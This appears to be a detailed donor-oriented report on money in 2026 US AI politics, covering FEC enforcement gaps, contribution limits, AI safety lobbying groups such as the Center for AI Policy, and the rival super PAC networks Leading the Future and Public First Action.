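The FEC's staff still collect and publish financial reports, and people still file complaints, but the FEC couldn't act on two that the Campaign Legal Center filed in 2026. The first, filed in May, alleged that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, American Mission and Think Big, used shell companies to hide how they were spending their money (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The second, filed in August, concerned a Louisiana contractor's $100,000 gift to a super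 PAC (Campaign Legal Center, *CLC Alleges Federal Contractor Illegally Contributed $100,000 to Letlow-Supporting Super PAC*, 2026).

Donors would be unwise to treat the FEC's lack of a quorum as permission to break the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that campaign finance law remains in force, that the FEC can enforce it once it regains a quorum, and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. But delay does help some violators. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 cases by December 2026, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for enforcement.

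On December 1 a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, and the full Senate seemed likely to confirm them before Democrats take control in January. The commission would then have two Republicans and two Democrats. Because enforcement takes four votes, any one commissioner could block a case.

The lack of a quorum also affects donors who want to obey the law, because the FEC can't issue advisory opinions until it has one. In the meantime, a donor with an unusual question, such as whether a gift through a new company is legal, has to rely on a lawyer's reading of old decisions.

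### State races

States set their own limits on donations to state candidates, and these limits vary widely. Texas does not cap individual donations to legislative candidates. New York allows an individual to give up to $3,000 to a State Assembly candidate and $5,000 to a State Senate candidate per election, and counts the primary and general as separate elections.

New York also lets corporations give directly to candidates within limits, as WAMC's *New York Democratic chair files an elections complaint against Zeldin* (2022) explains. Independent groups can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with campaigns. In 2026 one such group received $850,000 from an unidentified donor for one State Senate race, according to New York Focus' *Mystery Donor Spends Record-Breaking $850K on Jessica Ramos's Senate Challenger* (2026). That is 85 times what one person could give the candidate for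 both elections. An adviser at the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told New York Focus that using a shell company to hide the source of the money would be illegal.

The federal ban on donations from foreign nationals covers state races, but the ban on donations from federal contractors applies only to federal races. The think tank researcher with a consulting contract could therefore donate to a state legislator who is writing an AI safety bill. State election officials enforce state limits, so state races still have a regulator despite the FEC's troubles.

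### An example with $100,000

Suppose an engineer with a green card works for an AI company that is a federal contractor. At the start of 2026 the engineer has $100,000 to give and likes five House candidates and one candidate for the New York State Assembly. Neither the green card nor the employer's contract restricts these gifts. The table shows the most the engineer could give in 2026 and one legal way to divide the money.

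| Recipient | Maximum in 2026 | Possible gift |
|---|---|---|
| Five House candidates | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| One Assembly candidate | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| One PAC | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One national party committee | $44,300 | $0 |
| One super PAC | No cap | $30,000 |
| One 501(c)(4) | No cap | $24,000 |

If the engineer gives the $5,000 to a PAC that exists mainly to support one of the five House candidates, it could count toward the engineer's limit for that candidate, which the engineer has already reached.

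If two of the House candidates lose their primaries, their campaigns must return $3,500 each unless the engineer agrees to redesignate the money. The engineer could then give the $7,000 to two new candidates for the general election or add it to the super PAC gift.

An engineer on a work visa could legally make only the gift to the 501(c)(4), and only if the group kept the money out of elections. An engineer with a green card and a personal federal contract could also make the Assembly gift. That engineer could not give the other $70,000 to the House candidates, the PAC or the super PAC, but could spend it on lobbying through the 501(c)(4).

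## Groups that lobby for AI safety

Most of the engineer's $24,000 gift to a 501(c)(4) would go to salaries. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, needed about $133,000 a month for a staff of ten and spent over 90 percent of it on pay and health insurance. The gift would have covered five or six days of CAIP's expenses.

### What the money pays for

CAIP's staff put much of their effort into meeting congressional staffers. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), Tristan Williams, a former CAIP research fellow, counts 406 such meetings in two years. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so lobbyists first have to persuade staffers that the subject deserves more time. CAIP also held eight briefings and brought AI safety teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate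 some of the risks.

Lobbyists also help write bills. They may suggest changes to a lawmaker's draft or write a model bill for a lawmaker to introduce. Some groups commission polls to show that a bill is popular, and some organize constituents to call or visit their representatives.

Federal lobbyists must report their clients, spending and lobbying subjects every quarter. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March, for example, lists six lobbyists hired by a safety group, including a former chief of staff to a Democratic House member and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. They lobbied on the risks of "uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, as well as on chip exports, protection for AI whistleblowers and funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

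The bills listed in federal lobbying reports are limited evidence of what a group is lobbying for. Allegiance Strategies (2026), a lobbying firm, reported $30,000 in April-to-June income from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity. The firm listed about 25 bills, most of which had died when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. Federal reports also don't have to cover state lobbying or campaigns that ask the public to call Congress, so donors can learn little from them about groups that work mainly in those ways.

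### The main groups

The table covers seven groups. Most of the fundraising details come from Williams and date from 2025, so a donor should check that they are still current before giving.

| Group | Legal form | Main work | Scale | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Lobbies Congress on AI chips and national security | $310,000 of federal lobbying in 2025 | Seeking money |
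| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Lobbies Congress on many AI issues | $2.81 million of lobbying since April 2024 | Has had large grants |
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | Federal and state bills, with roots in youth organizing | Grants from at least two large funders | Seeking money |
| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) | Drafts and promotes state bills | Worked on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Welcomes gifts of any size |
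| ControlAI | 501(c)(4) | Briefs lawmakers and works with online video creators | Over 250 lawmakers briefed in four countries | Takes only $100,000 or more |
| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) | Local groups that contact and visit officials | Over 15 local groups and 100 meetings with policymakers | Seeking money |
| Humans First Action | 501(c)(4), with a sister charity | Conservative, populist campaigning | Town halls in 10 cities | Takes donations |

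The groups differ a lot in how directly they talk about catastrophe. ControlAI campaigns on preventing human extinction, and PauseAI US wants a global treaty that bans superintelligence until people know how to control it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also works on present harms and aims to be Washington's general source of advice on AI policy. Williams reports that ARI has the biggest team in the field. It has hired at least four outside lobbying firms, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress.

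The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has been registered to lobby since September 2023. It has a narrower agenda and supports measures such as verifying where exported AI chips end up.

For a donor with $1,000, the Secure AI Project looks like the best fit for practical reasons. It told Williams that it especially wanted more individual donors, at any amount, because they would show broad support. ARI has money from Coefficient Giving, and Encode has had grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on catastrophic risks, so a small gift to either group is less likely to determine whether a particular project happens.

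### What the spending totals count

Industry spends far more on lobbying than AI safety groups do. People who urge donors to support 501(c)(4)s have compared the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $310,000 with industry lobbying of more than $100 million in 2025, but both sides of that comparison are misleading.

Two totals for industry lobbying exceed $100 million. One, from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, is almost $130 million for 2025. It counts what outside lobbying firms earned from any client for work related to AI, and the search terms included self-driving cars and smart glasses. Some of these clients oppose AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against them, paid lobbyists over $1 million. Firms don't have to divide their fees by issue, so some of the money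 paid for work on other subjects. But the total leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, who do a large part of the industry's lobbying.

Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) gives the other total, more than $105 million. It covers all federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies, whether or not it concerned AI. Neither total shows how much companies spent opposing safety rules.

The $310,000 figure for safety groups is too low because it covers only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. ARI's $2.81 million averages roughly $1.4 million a year. That may count some payments twice, because an organization with its own lobbyists includes outside firms' fees in its expenses and the firms report the same fees as income. Even half of ARI's annual figure would be more than twice what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent.

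Lobbying reports also omit much of the cost of advocacy. CAIP reported spending $74,165 on lobbying from April to June 2025, according to Legis1, less than a fifth of the roughly $400,000 it cost to run the group for three months. Research, publicity and events account for much of the difference. Companies' reports omit similar costs.

Industry spending rose again in 2026. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that outside firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related lobbying in the first quarter, up 36 percent from a year earlier. This implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government's earlier analysis gave as the record, for the last quarter of that year. The two analyses must use different methods, so the $53 million can't be compared with the $130 million to measure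 growth.

Company filings give a firmer picture:

- Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, while Meta spent $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).
- In the second quarter Anthropic spent nearly $2 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Google $3.57 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).
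- Reflection AI (2026), a start-up, reported $290,000 for the second quarter and named a single lobbyist. That is almost as much as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in all of 2025.

Much of this lobbying concerned the companies' other interests. In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbying subjects included its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, and OpenAI's included copyright and cloud computing. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the companies employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. By comparison, CAIP had two lobbyists covering Congress when it ran out of money.

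Some large safety funders pay directly for lobbying. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which shares Coefficient Giving's former name, filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1. The reports don't list a subject, so the money may have been unrelated to AI. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised that amount by the end of June, but Public First Action is best known for its election work.

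### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of these groups. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it with three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill. They were the Center for AI Safety, Encode, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to provide public computing power for AI research.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents published a poll that described it in loaded terms. Supporters responded with a poll whose wording people on both sides had agreed on. In that poll, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent. The bill passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 and the State Senate 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

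The sponsors deserve some credit for the bill's content and for getting it through the legislature. Supporters blamed the veto on technology investors close to Newsom, including Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. That is plausible, but the donation alone doesn't show why Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year, is more likely to be a lobbying success. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored it, and also worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. But when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts to advise on AI rules, so California might have passed a modest law without the lobbying. The lobbying groups probably made SB 53 stronger or quicker to pass, though it is hard to tell by how much.

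### The moratorium and the preemption fight

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the main budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. ARI had lobbied on H.R. 1, so its donors probably paid for part of the opposition. But state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians also objected.

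The lopsided vote to remove the moratorium makes it harder to credit any one group. A compromise between Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had just collapsed, and even Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted for removal. Blackburn's refusal to go along mattered more than one would guess from the final count. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of performers' voices, which gave her reasons to object that had little to do with catastrophic risk. CAIP had laid off most of its staff by then, so the result did not depend on every safety group staying open.

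Supporters of preemption tried again at the end of 2025, with the annual defense bill, and failed again. The Senate's version of the bill also included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries such as China. Negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. Congressional leaders have good reason to remove anything that might delay a bill they have to pass, which helped both the safety groups defending state laws and Nvidia.

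In 2026 Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte continued to push for preemption, while Democrats including Representative Doris Matsui argued that states should keep their authority. Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing to override state AI laws. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, and its description doesn't distinguish between the kinds of preemption they might accept. National AI bills were taking shape by July but were unlikely to pass that year, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

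In late 2025, the White House and the leading AI companies mostly wanted as few rules as possible. By June 2026, the White House was more interested in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced ones, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Lobbying may have contributed to this shift, but so may public worry about AI, more capable models and the money that safety supporters were putting into elections. Before crediting a group with influence, a donor would want specific evidence, such as a bill whose text changed after the group proposed an edit.

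### Why the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

Congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills, according to Williams, though none of the three became law. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, but it still failed to find funding.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and be able to shut down frontier AI development in an emergency. In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure checks after half-hour calls. In 2025 eight funders and individual donors, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, turned CAIP down, and CAIP stopped most of its work in June. It estimates that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or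 $900,000.

Green-Lowe blamed funders' aversion to advocacy. Some funders told CAIP they no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer. Others preferred different projects or had heard that CAIP was a poor use of money, but none gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of its work. Williams says major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Williams also estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 15 percent, partly because funders don't publish all their grants.

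Other people suspected the funders had good reasons for doubting CAIP. Williams at first mostly blamed funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding team members left early. One skeptic also warned about adverse selection: if every well-informed funder has rejected a group, the small donors who step in are probably paying for something the funders had reason to avoid. Funders seldom criticize a group in public, so they may have had reasons they didn't share.

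Grants to other lobbying groups are evidence against the idea that funders were averse to lobbying in general. Open Philanthropy backed Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). But ARI is more moderate than CAIP, so funders could have avoided CAIP because it talked openly about catastrophe and asked for strong laws, even if they thought its staff were good. CAIP probably closed when other groups did not because funders had doubts about it in particular. Funders may also have set a high bar for advocacy, which would help explain why nobody gave CAIP time to fix its problems.

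A small donor can't settle this from public documents but can ask former staff and co-founders why they left. A past funder may say privately why it stopped giving. A group may have to keep the names of the offices that accepted its edits confidential, but it might be able to arrange a call with a staffer who worked with it.

The donor should also ask how long the group's money will last. In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000, barely enough for another month, so a gift of $10,000 could easily have gone toward the costs of closing. A conditional gift reduces this risk. CAIP raised money for one project through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, on the condition that it would receive nothing unless donors offered at least $50,000 in total.

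## Super PACs for and against AI regulation

Two months after the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work for lack of money, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with a planned budget of about $100 million. They modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections.

### Fairshake's model

Fairshake first raised an enormous sum. It then supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few who wanted stricter rules (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its two best-known targets were Democrats. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee.

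Both lost, though Brown might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. The threat still works as long as other lawmakers believe the money mattered. A senator who expects a $40 million attack for supporting a bill the crypto industry opposes may drop it without Fairshake having to spend anything.

A super PAC can credibly threaten to spend only while it has money left. Fairshake raised another $132.8 million in 2025, more than any other super PAC, according to the FEC (2026). Leading the Future ranked sixth, with $50.3 million.

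AI safety donors had no comparable organization in 2024. The main super PACs that favor AI safeguards all date from late 2025 or 2026. Some people worried about AI surely gave to candidates in 2024, but nobody can reliably total those gifts because federal filings list donors' employers but not their reasons for giving.

### Leading the Future

The lead committee passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 a fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who support data centers. The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation.

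Almost all the money the super PACs have disclosed came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave less. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. That total seems to count $5 million twice because the money moved from one committee to another, so the true figure is about $76 million.

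The network's own figures are much higher than those in its FEC filings. It said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS (2026). Its FEC filings for 2025 show $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand (Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026)). By April 2026 it was claiming more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

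Some of the difference is money for the network's nonprofits, which does not appear in the super PACs' filings. Some is probably pledges, such as the second $25 million that Brockman planned to give but withdrew.

Spending on candidates was lower still, at $37.3 million by November 22, about a quarter of what the network said it had raised. The network finished the election with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That leaves roughly $18 million of the disclosed money for everything else, including staff and grants to Build American AI.

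Half of the $37.3 million supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, $8.2 million, opposed one candidate, Alex Bores. The network spent nothing against Republicans. Fairshake's spending has a similar pattern, and the two groups share a strategist.

Separate committees also make it easier to send different messages to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes praise for candidates of both parties that is unrelated to AI. A Think Big advertisement said that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

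Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, argues that it is hard to protect people and encourage innovation through piecemeal state rules (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). The group's donors also say they want to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026).

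Critics think the network's real purpose is to discourage regulation of any kind. Its heavy spending against Bores supports that view, because he had sponsored a safety law. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. They see this as a sign that the network had drifted from its original goal.

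It also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures and pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. Its main opponent, Public First, ran advertisements for Donalds too, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

### Meta and other industry groups

Meta has focused on state races. Its super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates in 2026, and it joined Google in creating California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for the state's legislative races, according to Jenkins.

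An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists four Meta committees. American Tech Excellence held $45 million and META California $20 million, together the $65 million, but both were dormant in June. Forge the Future was active in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The tracker found only $1.9 million of spending by June. By August, more than $20 million had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, although that total may include money committees had received but not yet spent.

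Two other groups support the industry's side in federal politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates. Innovation Council Action, led by a former aide to President Trump, said it planned to spend $100 million. It is a 501(c)(4), so most of that money could not go to campaigns.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

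Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third, called Public First, mostly passes money to the other two.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It said of the first gift that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). It barred Public First Action from using either gift in federal elections.

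For two months after the first gift, many news outlets assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. The company disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on contributions by federal contractors. That ban is a likely reason for the restriction, because Anthropic had government contracts.

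Transformer concluded in April that Public First might be a "paper tiger". Its super PACs had spent only $3.48 million by then, and further election spending depended on other donors. Those donors gave generously, and the super PACs had spent $26.4 million on candidates by the start of December.

Anthropic's gifts probably helped with elections indirectly, because a 501(c)(4) can devote at most about half of its spending to elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend up to $40 million of other donors' money on elections. The group had passed about $24.3 million to its super PACs by the end of September. Without Anthropic's money, it would have had to use more of its other donations for non-election work.

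### How much came from individuals

Transformer lists $4.9 million in gifts to the Public First super PAC by September 30. Individuals gave $3.9 million of that, and the nonprofit gave the other $1 million. The largest individual donors were:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: $1 million
- Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher: $999,900
- Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley: $500,000
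- Shauna Kravec, an Anthropic employee: $500,000
- Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic: $400,000, plus $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs

Anthropic could not pay for Bores's campaign advertisements, but its staff could. Six of them, including Amodei, gave $3.15 million of the $3.9 million. Most of it arrived between June 8 and June 11, shortly before Bores's primary.

The other two super PACs got most of their money from the nonprofit, Public First Action. It gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that PAC raised, according to Transformer. It also gave Defending Our Values $7.9 million of its $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

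Excluding transfers between the super PACs, the network raised about $30 million by September 30. Named individuals gave about $4.3 million, or roughly 15 percent. About 80 percent came through the nonprofit from donors the public can't identify. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have given to Public First Action, so individuals probably supplied most of this money. Companies other than Anthropic may also have contributed.

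Small gifts make up very little of the money in these accounts. The listed gifts of $5,000 or less to the Public First super PAC total $10,150.

Individual donors are not necessarily independent of the AI industry. Leading the Future also gets nearly all its disclosed money from individuals, and Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans stand to gain from light regulation. Anthropic's employees also have a stake in their company, and critics suggest that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Cohen is a clearer example of a donor from outside the companies. He told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him and that he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can".

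Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and has given to both Democrats and Republicans, had a similar reason. He thought crypto money had too much influence over candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want a repeat, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The threat that made Fairshake effective therefore also brought in money for the other side of the AI dispute, whereas Fairshake had faced no well-funded rival.

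### The smaller safety groups

Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its backers include current and former OpenAI employees, two unions that represent teachers and professors, and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. By mid-October, its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) had raised a combined $11.7 million.

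Tomorrow Together, another new super PAC, is led by Democrats, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. It announced $4 million of spending in October, including $2.5 million for advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

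Gage counts two other groups, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, as allies of Public First. Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back. He co-founded the crypto company Ripple, which was one of Fairshake's main donors. Dream NYC drew support from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Unlike Brockman, the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

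AnthroPAC, Anthropic's PAC for its employees, can raise much less than these groups because a donor can give an ordinary PAC at most $5,000 a year. If 100 employees gave the maximum, AnthroPAC would raise $500,000 in a year, half of what Amodei gave to Public First. But it can give directly to campaigns, up to $5,000 per candidate per election.

### Helping friends or punishing opponents

Public First mostly rewards candidates, whereas Fairshake also punished them. Only about 5 percent of Public First's $26.4 million went against candidates. The network looks more Democratic than it was because $15 million went to supporting Bores. Outside his race, its Democratic arm spent $3.5 million and its Republican arm spent $7.9 million.

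Carson's stated aim is to ensure that officials who back AI safeguards never "stand alone". The network also believes a lasting law needs supporters in both parties. Leading the Future justifies its own bipartisan spending the same way, since a regulation bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Donors may end up helping a party they otherwise oppose. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and spent $740,000 against one of his primary rivals. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. A Democrat who gave to Public First to support AI regulation was therefore also helping Republicans try to win a House seat.

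Guardrails Alliance campaigns against candidates whom Leading the Future has supported. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The group wants candidates to see AI money as "politically toxic". Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the test was whether AI-backed candidates lost and whether people understood AI money as a central reason.

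A candidate can't block a super PAC's help, because the spending has to be independent. Guardrails Alliance may therefore punish a candidate for Leading the Future's decision. Candidates can protect themselves by publicly rejecting the support, and if a few did, that would be good evidence that the strategy works. Guardrails Alliance also risks attacking allies. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus replied that Gomez had been fighting for AI safeguards.

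Some Democrats also warn that campaigning against members of their party could elect Republicans who are less likely to regulate AI. That concern is reasonable in a close district but does not apply to Gomez, whose opponent was a democratic socialist.

Tomorrow Together avoids the problem by attacking only Republicans. It wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If it succeeds, Public First may find it harder to recruit Republicans, who would have less reason to support what voters see as a Democratic cause. A donor who gives to both groups could be paying for strategies that undermine each other.

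### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to more than $200 million. The main ones measure different things:

- Gage gives $72.3 million spent on federal races by November 6, using Transformer's tracker. The industry's side spent $27.9 million and the safety side $44.4 million.
- Stan gives $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats by early November, using Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.
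- Jenkins gives $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent by August, also from Tech Influence Watch.
- Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) gives more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent by June 12, for 17 groups.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. It includes gifts to nonprofits and counts Anthropic as part of the industry.

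A total of around $110 million is therefore closer to what the super PACs raised than to what they spent. The gap between $72 million and $79 million is harder to explain, because both trackers use FEC data on spending. Each tracker's editors choose which committees to include, as Transformer acknowledges for its own in *About This Tracker*, and the two trackers may process late or amended filings differently.

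Most of the difference is on the industry's side. Transformer's $27.9 million is probably too low, since in mid-October Hashim and Irwin had already reported $28.4 million for Leading the Future alone. White's tracker later showed $37.3 million for that network. In South Carolina's Senate race, Transformer recorded $3.2 million for the Republican, Darline Graham, and White recorded $5.2 million.

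White's tracker is less reliable on Public First's donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $12.9 million raised and $23.3 million spent by the network, so some gifts must be missing. It lists $2.9 million in receipts for Jobs and Democracy PAC, while Transformer lists $20.7 million.

Safety groups spent $44 million and their opponents spent $37 million, or about $82 million in total, based on the higher spending figure for each side. Public First spent $26 million of the safety groups' total, and smaller groups spent the other $18 million or so. Leading the Future raised far more than it spent, and some of its remaining $20 million may go into the 2028 elections.

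Donor figures are less current than spending figures because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two but report donations only periodically. The Public First figures stop at September 30. Building the Future had reported no donations by that date but later spent $2.5 million. The post-election reports, due at the FEC on December 3 and not included in these totals, should show who funded that spending.

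## State AI-bill authors who ran for Congress

Some of the people who funded the safety super PACs also gave directly to candidates, in much smaller amounts. Their favorites were three state legislators who had sponsored AI bills and ran for the US House in 2026: Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Wiener and Rutinel won seats, but Bores, who got the most help from safety donors, lost his primary.

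### Why campaigns prefer hard money

A campaign knows whether it most needs staff, rallies or door-to-door canvassing, while a super PAC mostly has to guess. Transformer also notes that a significant part of a super PAC's money goes to high salaries for its own employees.

Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and super PAC support second. A campaign controls its own message, but a super PAC can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. Steinhauser now runs The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group.

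Campaigns also pay less for airtime. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law requires television and radio stations to charge candidates the lowest rate that any advertiser pays for the same kind of slot. The law doesn't limit what stations charge super PACs. If a super PAC pays three times the candidate's rate, a $7,000 gift to the campaign buys as much airtime as $21,000 given to the super PAC. The discount doesn't apply to mail or online advertising, so it matters less in races that rely on those.

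Early gifts can also help a candidate attract endorsements, because party leaders, unions and other donors treat the fundraising totals that campaigns publicize as a sign of who can win. Rutinel's campaign told The Hill that it had raised more than $1.1 million in the first quarter of 2025, including over $400,000 on its first day. Wiener's exploratory committee, which let him raise money before he declared, took in $933,920, according to ProPublica's *Scott Wiener Congressional Exploratory Committee*. Money in a super PAC doesn't count toward a campaign's total, so it is a weaker signal.

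The drawback of hard money is the contribution limit. One person can give a super PAC $1 million, but a campaign would need 286 people giving the $3,500 maximum to raise that much for a primary.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a former engineer at the software company Palantir, was the RAISE Act's main author in the New York State Assembly. On October 20, 2025, he announced that he would run for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version of the act two months later.

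In February 2026, Bores published an eight-point plan for federal AI law. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* calls it unusually detailed for a candidate four months before a primary. The plan would have applied the original RAISE bill nationally, including its requirement for independent safety testing. It also called for diplomacy with China and contingency plans, such as a way to shut down AI development that turned catastrophic.

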